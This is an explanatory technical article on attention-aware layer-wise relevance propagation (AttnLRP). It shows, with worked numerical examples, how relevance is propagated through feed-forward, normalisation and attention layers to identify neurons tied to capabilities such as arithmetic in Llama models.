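# Finding neurons tied to capabilities in transformers with AttnLRP

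## What it means to tie a neuron to a capability

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) introduced attention-aware layer-wise relevance propagation (AttnLRP), a method for estimating how much each internal part of a transformer contributed to one of its outputs. Transformers are the neural networks behind current language models, and a large one contains hundreds of thousands of small units called neurons. The method traces a single output backwards through the network and gives each neuron a positive or negative share of it. Researchers rank neurons by these shares to find the ones a model relies on for a capability, such as arithmetic or answering in a given language. A high share on one prompt is not enough to show that a neuron is "for arithmetic", which takes further experiments.

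### One prompt through a transformer

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "226 − 68 =" as a running example in its study of Llama3-8B, an open language model from Meta. The model first splits the text into tokens, the units it works with. It represents each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so the prompt has four tokens: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. The model then looks up a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, for each token.

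These vectors are the starting point of what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. At any depth, the vector is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. A layer can cancel earlier information only by adding its negative.

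Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, which many papers call MLP layers. Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several heads, and each head adds a weighted mix of information from the positions it can draw on to the current position. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately. Nikankin and colleagues found that the two kinds of layer do fairly distinct jobs on arithmetic prompts. A few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the final position, which holds the equals sign, and feed-forward layers in the middle and late parts of the network build the answer there. When the researchers trained simple linear classifiers on the vectors at each layer, the classifiers could recover the answer with high accuracy only at the final position, and only from layer 16 onwards.

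Finally, the model multiplies the last position's vector by an output matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a logit, which is a raw score for that token as the next one. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. If the model gets the subtraction right, 158 has the highest logit.

### What a feed-forward neuron does

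A feed-forward layer expands the vector at a position into a much longer list of activations, about 14,000 of them in the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, and then uses an output matrix to bring that list back to the length of the residual stream. A neuron is one entry in the long list, read just before the output matrix. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, work from a way of writing the layer that makes each neuron's part visible:

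$$\text{output} = \sum_n h_n \mathbf{v}_n$$

Here $h_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$ at this position on this prompt, and $\mathbf{v}_n$ is the neuron's row of the output matrix. Some models also add a constant bias vector, which the formula in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes. The rows are fixed after training, so the prompt changes only the activations. A neuron's immediate effect is therefore to add a scaled copy of its row to the residual stream, with the direction reversed if the activation is negative.

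Nikankin and colleagues give the example of neuron 12439 in layer 24. It activates strongly on subtraction prompts whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its output row raises the logits of number tokens in that range. On "226 − 68 =" it raises the logit of 158, but also those of 151 and 179, so it cannot single out the answer alone. The model gets to 158 because many neurons with different patterns each raise that logit a little.

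This kind of overlap seems to be normal. In the 16-layer language model that Geva and colleagues examined, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of their examples, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron in it.

### Dividing one output into shares

Attribution means dividing one output number among the components that produced it. That number, called the target output, is usually a logit or the difference between two logits. The choice affects the result, because a neuron that raises the logits of all number tokens by the same amount contributes to the logit for 158 but not to the difference between the logits for 158 and 157.

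For a neuron in the last layer, the division is nearly plain arithmetic. The residual stream is a sum and the output matrix is linear, so if we ignore the normalisation step just before that matrix, the neuron's contribution to the logit is its activation times the dot product of its output row and the weights for 158. But neuron 12439 is in layer 24 of 32. Later layers take its contribution as part of their input, transform it together with everything else in the stream, and add their own results. We therefore need a rule for how much credit for those results goes back to the neuron.

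Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of such rules. It starts with the target output and redistributes it layer by layer towards the input. The share that reaches a component is its relevance, which is positive if the component counted towards the target output and negative if it counted against it. The rules aim for conservation, meaning that the relevance in each layer adds up to the same total.

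Conservation allows many ways to divide a score among its inputs. Suppose three inputs contribute +5, +3 and −2 to a score of 6. One can assign them exactly those amounts, or split the 6 in proportion to their absolute sizes, which gives 3, 1.8 and 1.2. Both divisions add up to 6, but the proportional one gives a positive share to the input that lowered the score. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) uses a counterexample of this kind to show that conservation alone neither determines a unique division nor guarantees a meaningful one. A relevance score therefore depends on the rules used to compute it, and different rules can rank the same neurons differently.

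### From image pixels to neurons in language models

Bach and colleagues devised LRP for image classifiers, where the shares show which pixels counted for or against a label such as "cat". *What is relevant in a text document?* extended the approach to text classifiers. According to Achtibat and colleagues, Ding and colleagues were the first to apply LRP to attention layers, in a 2017 study of machine translation.

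In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues used LRP to rank whole components of a transformer. They scored the 48 attention heads in the encoder of a translation model, the half that processes the source sentence, by their contribution to the highest logit. In each layer, a few heads scored far above the rest. They also pruned heads using a separate procedure that did not rely on the LRP scores. On an English–Russian dataset, they could remove 38 of the 48 heads with a loss of 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. Heads with recognisable functions, such as linking a verb to its subject, tended to be removed last. However, they kept training the encoder while they pruned it, so the remaining heads could adapt, and the result is not quite a measure of what the original model needed.

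The older LRP rules worked poorly for attention. Some broke conservation or produced numerically unstable scores, and a 2022 version, CP-LRP, avoided these problems by treating the attention weights as constants. AttnLRP adds rules for the softmax and for the matrix products inside attention. It is most useful here because one backward pass produces, as a by-product, a relevance value for every internal neuron, without a separate experiment on each.

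Researchers often look for these neurons in feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters (Geva et al.). Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* that these layers store facts. They gave BERT, an earlier transformer that fills in blanks, prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". To score a neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its actual value in 20 steps and summed the derivative of the correct answer's probability at each step. This method is called integrated gradients and is different from LRP. They kept the neurons that scored highly across most rewordings of the same fact, reasoning that this would filter out neurons that respond to grammar or to a particular word, and called the remaining ones knowledge neurons.

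That left about four neurons per fact. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons that Dai and colleagues had picked only for being highly active lowered the probability by just 1.5%, so strong activation is a poor guide to importance. But most of the probability remained even after the 29% reduction, which suggests that the selected neurons carry at most part of the fact. Later researchers have also questioned how well the label "knowledge" fits.

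Achtibat and colleagues used the same term and looked in the same place. In Phi-1.5, a small language model, they traced the prediction "Arctic" for a prompt about where ice bears live and found that one neuron in layer 17 stood out. This neuron also activates on sentences about cold weather. When they switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron, found through a prompt about sugar, the model's output placed the bears in a candy store. Because they made both changes together, the result doesn't show how much the cold-weather neuron mattered.

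### Three claims about one neuron

Nikankin and colleagues found neuron 12439 by other means. But suppose we ran AttnLRP backwards from the logit for 158 in the earlier example, "226 − 68 =", and this neuron received one of the highest relevance scores in the network. A researcher might then make any of three claims about it.

The most modest claim is that the neuron received a high score on a particular prompt. This claim describes how the propagation rules divided the target output's value. The backward pass is enough evidence for it, provided the researcher states the prompt, the target output and the rules so that others can repeat the calculation.

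A stronger claim is that the answer depends on the neuron. Testing this requires an intervention, usually an ablation, in which researchers replace the neuron's activation with zero, its average, or its value on another prompt, then run the model again. Nikankin and colleagues used values from another prompt. For example, they would insert activations from "21 + 17 =" one component at a time into the run on "226 − 68 =", then measure how far the probability of 158 fell and that of 38 rose. A high relevance score doesn't guarantee that ablating the neuron will change the answer. Other neurons also push towards 158, so its logit may drop while it remains the top answer, and later layers may make up part of the loss. It makes sense to report both the change in the logit and whether the answer changed, alongside the same figures for other neurons from the same layer, since disturbing the network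 at all may cause some of the damage.

The strongest claim is that the neuron serves arithmetic in general and little else. This is almost certainly false of neuron 12439, but no experiment on this one prompt could show that. The neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, so it could be decisive for "226 − 68 =" and inactive on "40 − 12 =". For each of the four basic operators, roughly 45% of the important neurons were important for that operator alone.

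Sets of neurons have a better chance of covering a whole operation. When Nikankin and colleagues kept about 200 neurons in each middle and late feed-forward layer and replaced the others with their averages, the correct answer's logit stayed close to the highest. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a far smaller group of 28 neurons in layer 18 of the related model Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer. They selected these neurons without AttnLRP, choosing those whose output rows point into the part of the residual stream that holds the sum. Zeroing the 28 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in the layer instead left it at 86%.

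The same group is also involved in tasks other than plain sums. Asked what month comes six months after August, the model appears to add 6 and 8, get 14, and convert that to February. The neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified for months (16), weekdays (15) and hours (26) all fall within the 28, apart from one in the hours set. This is good evidence that the group is used broadly for addition, since the tasks look quite different. Showing that it does little else requires tasks without addition, because a group used for addition everywhere could also be used for those tasks.

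### What counts as a capability

Whether a neuron is tied to arithmetic depends on what "arithmetic" covers. Here, a capability means above-chance performance on a defined family of tasks, measured on prompts not used to select the neurons.

The family of prompts has to be defined precisely enough to sample from, as in "subtraction of whole numbers, with both operands and the result between 0 and 1,000". "Mathematical ability" is too vague. Held-out prompts matter because a search over hundreds of thousands of neurons will always find some that happen to suit the examples it used. Nikankin and colleagues used 100 prompts per operator to find the relevant components and another 100 to evaluate them. Changing the wording is a harder test than changing the numbers, and Feucht and colleagues found that their 28 neurons also mattered in prompt templates not used to select them.

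The meaning of a drop in accuracy depends on the chance level. In the addition task, both numbers run from 1 to 100, so the best constant guess, 101, is right 1% of the time. A model that still scores 24% after the ablation has lost most, but not all, of its ability to add. In the weekday task, a constant guess is right about 14% of the time, so a score of 24% would show much less remaining ability.

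Controls have to rule out other explanations for the effect of ablating the neurons. One control uses prompts that contain numerals but require no calculation. If the ablation also stops the model from copying "158" out of a sentence, the neurons may help produce number tokens and have little to do with subtraction. Testing the ablated model on ordinary text without numbers shows whether the ablation has damaged it generally. Ablating an equal number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers shows how much harm to expect from any ablation of that size.

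Specificity is the degree to which changing a set of neurons harms the chosen capability and leaves others intact. In a simple test of this, Dai and colleagues zeroed the output rows of the 20 neurons that recurred most often across facts about people's birthplaces. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the right words, rose by 107% on birthplace prompts and by 1% on prompts about other relations. The effect was less selective for places of work, where the figures were 141% and 10%. Both comparisons cover only fill-in-the-blank facts, so they don't show how the same change would affect capabilities such as grammar or translation.

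## Passing relevance back through feed-forward layers and normalisation

AttnLRP works backward from the target output. At each operation, it divides the relevance of every output among the inputs. Nearly all of its rules come from one formula and a choice of how to handle a remainder.

### The general rule

Take an operation with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $f_j(x)$. Achtibat and colleagues approximate it with a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function with the straight line that touches it at a chosen reference point $\tilde{x}$:

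$$f_j(x) \approx f_j(\tilde{x}) + \sum_i J_{ji}\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

Here $J_{ji}$ is the derivative of output $j$ with respect to input $i$ at the reference point. Now multiply out the bracket and collect everything that isn't proportional to an input in a single term, $\tilde{b}_j$:

$$f_j(x) = \sum_i J_{ji}\,x_i + \tilde{b}_j$$

This equation is exact, because $\tilde{b}_j$, the bias term, also contains the approximation error. It splits the output into one part per input and a remainder. If output $j$ has relevance $R_j$, each part receives the same fraction of $R_j$ as it supplied of $f_j(x)$:

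$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = J_{ji}\,x_i\,\frac{R_j}{f_j(x)} \qquad\qquad R_{b \leftarrow j} = \tilde{b}_j\,\frac{R_j}{f_j(x)}$$

An input that feeds several outputs adds up what it receives from each.

The bias term's share of the relevance goes no further back, so the inputs together may receive less than $R_j$, or more if the bias term is negative. Bach and colleagues treated a bias as one more neuron, with a constant activation of one, and counted its relevance as preserved. One can also divide the bias term's share equally among the inputs, or leave the bias term out and scale up the rest. Achtibat and colleagues warn that an equal division can assign relevance to an input whose value is exactly zero, so the next step back has to divide by zero. They also warn that leaving the bias out can reverse signs. If an input contributes −1 and the bias contributes 2 to an output of 1, the input's share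 of the relevance is −1/1 = −1. Without the bias, the total is −1 and the input's share becomes −1/−1 = 1.

AttnLRP includes a bias term for an operation only if the operation's output is nonzero when all its inputs are zero. The softmax therefore keeps a bias term, while multiplication and normalisation, which output zero in that case, have none.

### Linear layers and activations

A linear layer computes $z_j = \sum_i W_{ji} x_i + b_j$. It is already a straight line, so the expansion is the same at every reference point, with $J_{ji} = W_{ji}$ and $\tilde{b}_j = b_j$. The result is the ε-rule:

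$$R_i = \sum_j W_{ji}\,x_i\,\frac{R_j}{z_j + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant ε takes the sign of $z_j$ and keeps the denominator away from zero. Without it, the rule is numerically unstable, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes. For example, contributions of 100 and −99.99 sum to 0.01, so their shares become 10,000 and −9,999 times $R_j$. Achtibat and colleagues use the ε-rule for all linear layers in language models. In image transformers, where the scores were noisy, they use the γ-rule, a variant that gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the output.

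An activation function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, has one input and one output, so AttnLRP passes the relevance through it unchanged. This is called the identity rule.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Consider a network with inputs $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = -1$, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 2 \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(-x_2) = 1 \qquad y = 3h_1 - 2h_2 = 4$$

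The backward pass begins with a relevance of 4 at the output. The first neuron contributed $3 \times 2 = 6$ and the second $-2 \times 1 = -2$, so with ε set to zero they receive those amounts as relevance. The identity rule passes 6 and −2 back through the ReLUs unchanged.

Before its ReLU, the first neuron had a value of 2, with 3 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$. Its relevance of 6 therefore splits into $\tfrac{3}{2} \times 6 = 9$ for $x_1$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2} \times 6 = -3$ for $x_2$. The second neuron's value came entirely from $x_2$, so $x_2$ receives all of that neuron's relevance of −2. In total, $x_1$ receives 9 and $x_2$ receives −5. The relevances of the inputs add up to 4, as do those of the neurons, as conservation requires.

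The second neuron has negative relevance because it lowered the output, which would otherwise have been 6. The input $x_2$ lowers the output in two ways, by reducing the first neuron's activation and by switching on the second. Its relevance is negative because its current value is negative. Near this input, $y = 3x_1 + 5x_2$, so increasing $x_2$ from −1 towards zero would raise the output.

A share can also exceed the whole output. Here $x_1$ receives 9, which is 225% of the output of 4, and the −5 offsets the excess. In a large network, positive and negative shares may cancel on a much bigger scale, so a statement such as "this neuron accounts for 40% of the logit" means little without the size of the shares with the opposite sign.

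A component's share can also differ from its leave-one-out effect, which is the change in the target output when that component alone is removed. The two agree for both neurons because the output is a weighted sum of them. Setting $h_1$ to zero lowers the output by 6, and setting $h_2$ to zero raises it by 2. But setting $x_1$ to zero switches off the first neuron and takes the output from 4 to −2, a drop of 6, while the share of $x_1$ is 9. The backward pass treats the first neuron's ReLU as active, as it was on this input, and doesn't account for it switching off as $x_1$ falls to zero.

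### When relevance equals input times gradient

Input times gradient is a shorter way to get the same numbers. It scores a value by multiplying it by the derivative of the target output with respect to that value. Here the derivatives are 3 for $x_1$ and 5 for $x_2$, so the scores are $3 \times 3 = 9$ and $-1 \times 5 = -5$.

The match is general for ReLU networks without biases. Suppose the relevance of each output of a linear layer is $R_j = z_j \, \partial y / \partial z_j$. The ε-rule with ε at zero then gives

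$$R_i = \sum_j W_{ji}\,x_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j} = x_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}$$

where the second step is the chain rule. An active ReLU has a slope of 1 and an output equal to its input, so the identity rule changes nothing. An inactive one has an output of zero and receives no relevance. The relation holds at the output, where the derivative is 1, and each step back preserves it.

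If biases keep their shares of the relevance, the match still holds, but the relevance of the inputs no longer adds up to the output. If the first neuron has a bias of 1, for example, its activation becomes 3 and the output becomes 7. The inputs still receive 9 and −5, and the remaining 3 goes to the bias. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) suggests setting every bias to zero to check an implementation, since the relevance of the input tokens should then add up to the logit.

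Most current language models use smooth activation functions, and for these the match breaks. Take SiLU, the one in the Llama models:

$$\text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Arras and colleagues show that the identity rule amounts to replacing an activation function $g$ with multiplication by the constant $g(z)/z$, which for SiLU is $\sigma(z)$. This constant is the slope of the line from the origin to the point $(z, g(z))$ on the curve, whereas the derivative is the slope of the curve at that point.

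| Input to SiLU | Slope under the identity rule | True derivative |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | −0.091 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.072 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.928 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 1.091 |

At an input of −1, the identity rule passes back nearly four times as much relevance as the derivative would. At −2, the rule and the derivative have opposite signs, because SiLU is negative there and rises back towards zero as its input becomes more negative. The derivative describes the effect of a tiny change in the input, while the identity rule uses the function's whole value, measured from zero. A Taylor expansion at the input itself would use the derivative and assign the difference to a bias term, which would receive 73% of the relevance at −1.

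### The product in a gated feed-forward layer

In the Llama models, each feed-forward neuron is the product of two numbers. The layer multiplies its input by two separate weight matrices, applies SiLU to one of the results, and multiplies the two together entry by entry:

$$h_n = \text{SiLU}(a_n)\,b_n$$

The first factor works as a gate, since a value near zero shuts the neuron off whatever the second factor is.

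Input times gradient counts a product twice. If the factors are 2 and 3, the activation is 6. The derivative with respect to each factor is the other factor, so input times gradient assigns $2 \times 3 = 6$ to each, a total of 12. In the Taylor expansion, a bias term of −6 makes up the difference. AttnLRP leaves that term out or divides it equally between the factors, and either way each factor receives half of the neuron's relevance. This is called the uniform rule, or half rule. *RelP* (2025) and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also use it for gated layers, in methods that combine LRP-style rules with a comparison between two prompts.

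Achtibat and colleagues reach the same split using Shapley values, a game-theory method that averages what each participant adds over every order in which the participants could join. Both factors start at zero. Setting the first to its actual value adds nothing, because the product is still zero, and setting the second adds the full 6. Each factor comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 3.

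The argument for an equal split assumes a baseline of zero. Suppose that on another prompt the second factor is still 3 but the gate drops from 2 to 0.1. The gate explains the entire difference between the prompts, yet on the first prompt the uniform rule gives it only half of the neuron's relevance. Conservation doesn't determine the split, because giving all the relevance to one factor, as CP-LRP does for the products in attention, also preserves the total. When an operation multiplies more than two numbers, the shares can also depend on the order of multiplication.

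These choices don't change the gated neuron's own score, because the backward pass reaches the neuron's activation before it reaches the product or the SiLU. The split does affect the scores of neurons in earlier layers, which receive part of their relevance through this neuron.

### Normalisation

Llama models normalise the residual stream each time a layer reads it, and once more before the final output matrix. They use RMSNorm, which divides every entry of the vector by the vector's root mean square:

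$$y_j = \frac{x_j}{g(x)}, \qquad g(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_k x_k^2 + \epsilon}$$

This ϵ is a small constant built into the model and is unrelated to the one in the ε-rule. LayerNorm, an older variant, first subtracts the vector's average and then divides by its standard deviation. Both also multiply each entry by a learned weight, and LayerNorm adds a learned offset. The ε-rule can handle the subtraction, weights and offset because they are linear, but the division is more difficult.

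Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, the paper that introduced CP-LRP, worked out what happens if one expands LayerNorm at its actual input, which is the same as using input times gradient:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\text{Var}[x] + \epsilon}\right) \sum_j R(y_j)$$

With a variance of 1 and a typical ϵ of $10^{-6}$, about one millionth of the relevance gets through and the bias term absorbs the other 99.9999%. (Achtibat and colleagues put the absorbed share at 99%, which understates it.)

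Normalisation removes scale, so doubling every entry of $x$ leaves the output almost unchanged. The sum of each input times its derivative measures how the output responds when all inputs grow by the same proportion, so for a normalised vector this sum must be close to zero. Individual terms can still be large, as long as they cancel.

For example, the vector (7, 1) has a root mean square of 5, ignoring ϵ, so its normalised entries are 1.4 and 0.2. If the second normalised entry is the target output, input times gradient assigns 0.196 to the input entry 1 and −0.196 to the input entry 7. These sum to zero, although the target output is 0.2.

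AttnLRP follows Ali and colleagues in holding the normalising factor $g(x)$ fixed at its value for the prompt. Normalisation then amounts to multiplying by a constant, so each output entry passes all its relevance to the matching input entry. In the example, the 1 receives the full 0.2 and the 7 receives nothing.

Achtibat and colleagues also derive the rule from a Taylor expansion around zero, without allowing a separate bias term. At zero, each output entry responds only to its own input entry. This explains where the relevance goes, but it only weakly supports the rule as an approximation. The slope at zero is $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, usually 1,000, while a vector with a root mean square of 1 passes through the layer almost unchanged. The discarded bias term has to contain nearly all of that mismatch.

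The better argument for the rule is that it works in practice. Ali and colleagues tested it by starting from a sentence made of blank tokens and restoring the real tokens in order of relevance. A good ranking makes the classifier's probability for the correct label rise early, so they scored each ranking by the area under the probability curve. On a set of film-review sentences, input times gradient scored 0.847. Holding the normalising factor constant raised the score to 0.907, while doing the same with the attention weights raised it only to 0.855. Both changes together gave 0.908. The normalisation rule alone also improved on input times gradient on the other eight datasets, two of which involved images or molecules instead of text. These tests evaluate rankings of parts of the input, so they don't show how well the rule ranks neurons.

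### What a fixed normalising factor ignores

A neuron that writes to the residual stream affects the output in two ways. It adds a vector to the stream, and it changes the stream's norm, which changes how much the next normalisation shrinks everything else in the stream. When $g(x)$ is held fixed, AttnLRP assigns relevance only for the first effect.

The omission can be large. In the two-entry example, the 7 receives no relevance for the target output of 0.2, although it reduces that output, only by making the vector longer. Setting the 7 to zero lowers the root mean square from 5 to 0.71 and raises the target output to 1.41, seven times its previous value.

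The rule can also overstate the effect of removing neurons. Suppose a group of neurons in the last layer adds a vector that points in the same direction as the whole stream and makes up 20% of its length. The rule gives the group 20% of every logit. Removing these neurons shortens the stream to 80% of its length without changing its direction. The final RMSNorm scales it back up, so no logit changes.

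Both cases are extreme. If the group's vector were at right angles to the rest of the stream, removing it would shorten the stream by only about 2%. A single neuron usually adds a small part of a vector with thousands of entries, so its effect on the scale should normally be slight. The risk is greater for neurons with unusually large outputs and for large sets of neurons whose outputs point in similar directions. A researcher can check these cases by comparing the stream's root mean square with and without the neurons, which takes one extra run of the model.

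### The score of a neuron

Together, these rules give a simple formula for a neuron's relevance. Write the relevance of any value $z$ in the network as $R = z\,c$. The coefficient $c$ is 1 at the target output, and each rule determines how to carry it one step back:

| Operation | Coefficient passed back |
|---|---|
| Linear layer | $c_i = \sum_j W_{ji}\,c_j$ |
| Activation function $g(z)$ | $c_{\text{in}} = \dfrac{g(z)}{z}\,c_{\text{out}}$ |
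| Product of $a$ and $b$ | $c_a = \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,c_{\text{out}}$ and $c_b = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,c_{\text{out}}$ |
| Normalisation | $c_{\text{in}} = c_{\text{out}} / g(x)$, with $g(x)$ fixed |

The first row is the ordinary chain rule. The other three replace a derivative with something else, so $c$ is a modified gradient. Arras and colleagues prove that relevance computed this way equals the relevance given by the explicit rules. The calculation also needs no ε, because it never divides by a sum that might be close to zero.

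A feed-forward neuron with activation $h_n$ adds $h_n \mathbf{v}_n$ to the residual stream, where $\mathbf{v}_n$ is its row of the output matrix. Let $\mathbf{c}$ be the vector of coefficients that the backward pass has reached in the stream just after that layer. The neuron's score is then

$$R_n = h_n\,(\mathbf{v}_n \cdot \mathbf{c})$$

In the last layer, $\mathbf{c}$ is the set of output weights for the target token, adjusted for the final normalisation, so the formula reduces to the direct calculation that works for any last-layer neuron. For neuron 12439 in layer 24, $\mathbf{c}$ also includes every route through the layers above, such as a later neuron that takes this one's output as input. A neuron scores highly only if it is active and the rest of the network uses the direction it writes in, so even a very active neuron can score close to zero.

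The scores of the neurons in one feed-forward layer don't normally add up to the target output, because part of the relevance bypasses the layer and stays in the residual stream. It also doesn't make sense to add up scores from different layers. Some of the relevance of a neuron in layer 24 passes to the neurons in earlier layers that activated it, so the sum would count it twice. In the small network, the neurons' scores (6 and −2) and the inputs' scores (9 and −5) both add up to 4 because they divide the same relevance.

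Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use the same formula to score neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, counting each neuron at each token position separately. They also used integrated gradients, on sentences where a verb has to agree with its subject, to compare activations read before the output matrix with the entries of that matrix's output vector. The activations gave sets of important units about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a significance that individual entries of the output vector lack.

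Arora and colleagues hold the attention weights constant, so their scores differ somewhat from AttnLRP scores. A neuron's score includes its effect on the information that later attention heads copy from its position, but not its effect on which positions those heads attend to.

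## Passing relevance back through attention

When an attention head copies information to a token position, that position supplies a query vector $\mathbf{Q}$, and every position the head can draw on supplies a key $\mathbf{K}_i$ and a value $\mathbf{V}_i$. The model makes each of these by multiplying the normalised residual stream at that position by a weight matrix. The head then computes

$$x_i = \frac{\mathbf{Q}\cdot\mathbf{K}_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad s_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}, \qquad \mathbf{O} = \sum_i s_i \mathbf{V}_i$$

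where $d$ is the length of the query. The $x_i$ are attention logits, raw scores for positions rather than for next tokens. The softmax turns them into attention weights $s_i$, which are positive and add up to 1. On "226 − 68 =", a head that copies the first operand to the equals sign would have a query there that matches the key at 226, and so a high attention weight on 226. A further matrix multiplication and an addition put the head's output into the residual stream. Both are linear, so the ε-rule covers them.

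You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write out the backward route in full. Relevance goes from the output to the weights and values, from the weights through the softmax to the attention logits, and from there to the queries and keys. AttnLRP needs only two rules for this, one for products of matrices and one for the softmax. (*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) extends this approach by defining LRP rules for elementary tensor operations instead of whole modules.)

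### From the output to the weights and values

Each entry $O_p$ of the output is a sum of products $s_i V_{ip}$. The ε-rule divides the entry's relevance among the products according to their size, and the uniform rule then gives half of each product's relevance to each factor. Leaving out ε and marking incoming relevance with a prime, the result is

$$R(s_i) = \sum_p \frac{s_i V_{ip}}{2\,O_p}\,R'_p \qquad\qquad R(V_{ip}) = \frac{s_i V_{ip}}{2\,O_p}\,R'_p$$

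If several receiving positions draw on the same value, it adds up its shares from all of them.

The 2 in the denominator prevents double counting. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) proved that applying the ordinary rule to both sides of a matrix product does not generally preserve total relevance. Achtibat and colleagues show that it doubles the total, because the weights and the values each receive all the relevance.

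An attention head that reads from two positions, with logits 2 and 0 and scalar values 1 and −1, has weights of 0.881 and 0.119, so its output is 0.881 − 0.119 = 0.762. If this output has a relevance of 1, the first weight-value product receives 0.881/0.762 = 1.157 and the second receives −0.157. Each product's relevance is split equally between its weight and its value, so the first weight and value receive 0.578 each, and the second weight and value receive −0.078 each. The weights therefore receive 0.5 in total, and so do the values.

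### Through the softmax

Raising one attention logit raises that position's weight and lowers all the others. AttnLRP accounts for this by expanding the softmax at the actual attention logits, which gives

$$R_i = x_i\Big(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

The bracket takes the relevance a position's weight received and subtracts its proportional share, which is the attention weight times the total relevance. In the example, the first weight received 0.578, and its proportional share is 0.881 × 0.5 = 0.440. The difference is 0.138, and multiplying by the attention logit of 2 gives 0.276. The second logit is zero, so it receives nothing. The softmax passes on 0.276 of its 0.5, and the bias term absorbs the other 0.224.

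The bracketed term for a position is positive only if that position's value supports the target output more than the head's average output does. If every position had the same value, all the bracketed terms would be zero. This makes sense for the queries and keys, since shifting attention between positions would then not change the head's output.

Achtibat and colleagues accept losing some relevance to the bias term because a softmax over $N$ positions gives each position a weight of $1/N$ even when every attention logit is zero. They don't think the logits should get credit for this default weight.

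This is a good argument for having a bias term, but it doesn't explain the term's size. With equal weights, the head in the example would output 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the default contributes nothing to the actual output of 0.762. The entire 0.224 that the bias term absorbs is error from approximating a curve with a straight line. The argument fits better if the values are 3 and 1. Equal weights would then produce 2 of the actual output of 2.762, and 0.362 of the bias term's 0.424 corresponds to that default.

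The approximation gets worse as a head puts more of its attention on one token. The table varies the first attention logit while holding the second at 0 and the values at 1 and −1.

| First attention logit | Its weight | Relevance passed on | Absorbed by bias term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.480 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.276 | 0.224 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.034 | 0.466 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 0.4995 |

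In every row, setting the first attention logit to zero would reduce the output to zero. In the last row, however, that logit receives almost no relevance because the rule relies on the slope of the softmax. The softmax is nearly flat there, so a small change in the logit hardly affects the weights.

Achtibat and colleagues discuss this problem for the softmax that turns the model's final logits into probabilities. If the model is almost certain of its answer, relevance traced back from the probability would stop at that softmax, so they remove it and start from the logit. They correctly point out that relevance can still reach the values inside attention, but the values receive only their own half, and the half that went to the weights of a decisive head is almost entirely lost.

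This loss of relevance also affects the zero-bias check that Arras and colleagues suggest for implementations. The softmax's bias term isn't a parameter you can set to zero. Under AttnLRP, the relevance of the input tokens therefore usually won't add up to the logit, even if the code is correct, unless you also count the relevance that the softmax layers absorbed.

### From attention logits to queries and keys

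An attention logit is a sum of products of query and key entries, so the matrix-product rule applies again. In the example, the query and the first key each receive 0.138. The ε-rule then passes the relevance back through the three weight matrices to the residual stream. The query's share goes to the receiving position, and the keys' and values' shares go to the positions the head attends to.

All this becomes simpler if we write relevance as a value times a coefficient, $R = z\,c$, as for feed-forward layers. The softmax rule turns into

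$$c_i = s_i\Big(c'_i - \sum_j s_j\,c'_j\Big)$$

which is just the ordinary derivative of the softmax. A matrix product passes back half of the ordinary derivative to each factor. Within a single attention layer, AttnLRP is therefore input times gradient with a factor of one half at each product. The values get half of what input times gradient would give them. Queries and keys lie behind two products and get a quarter.

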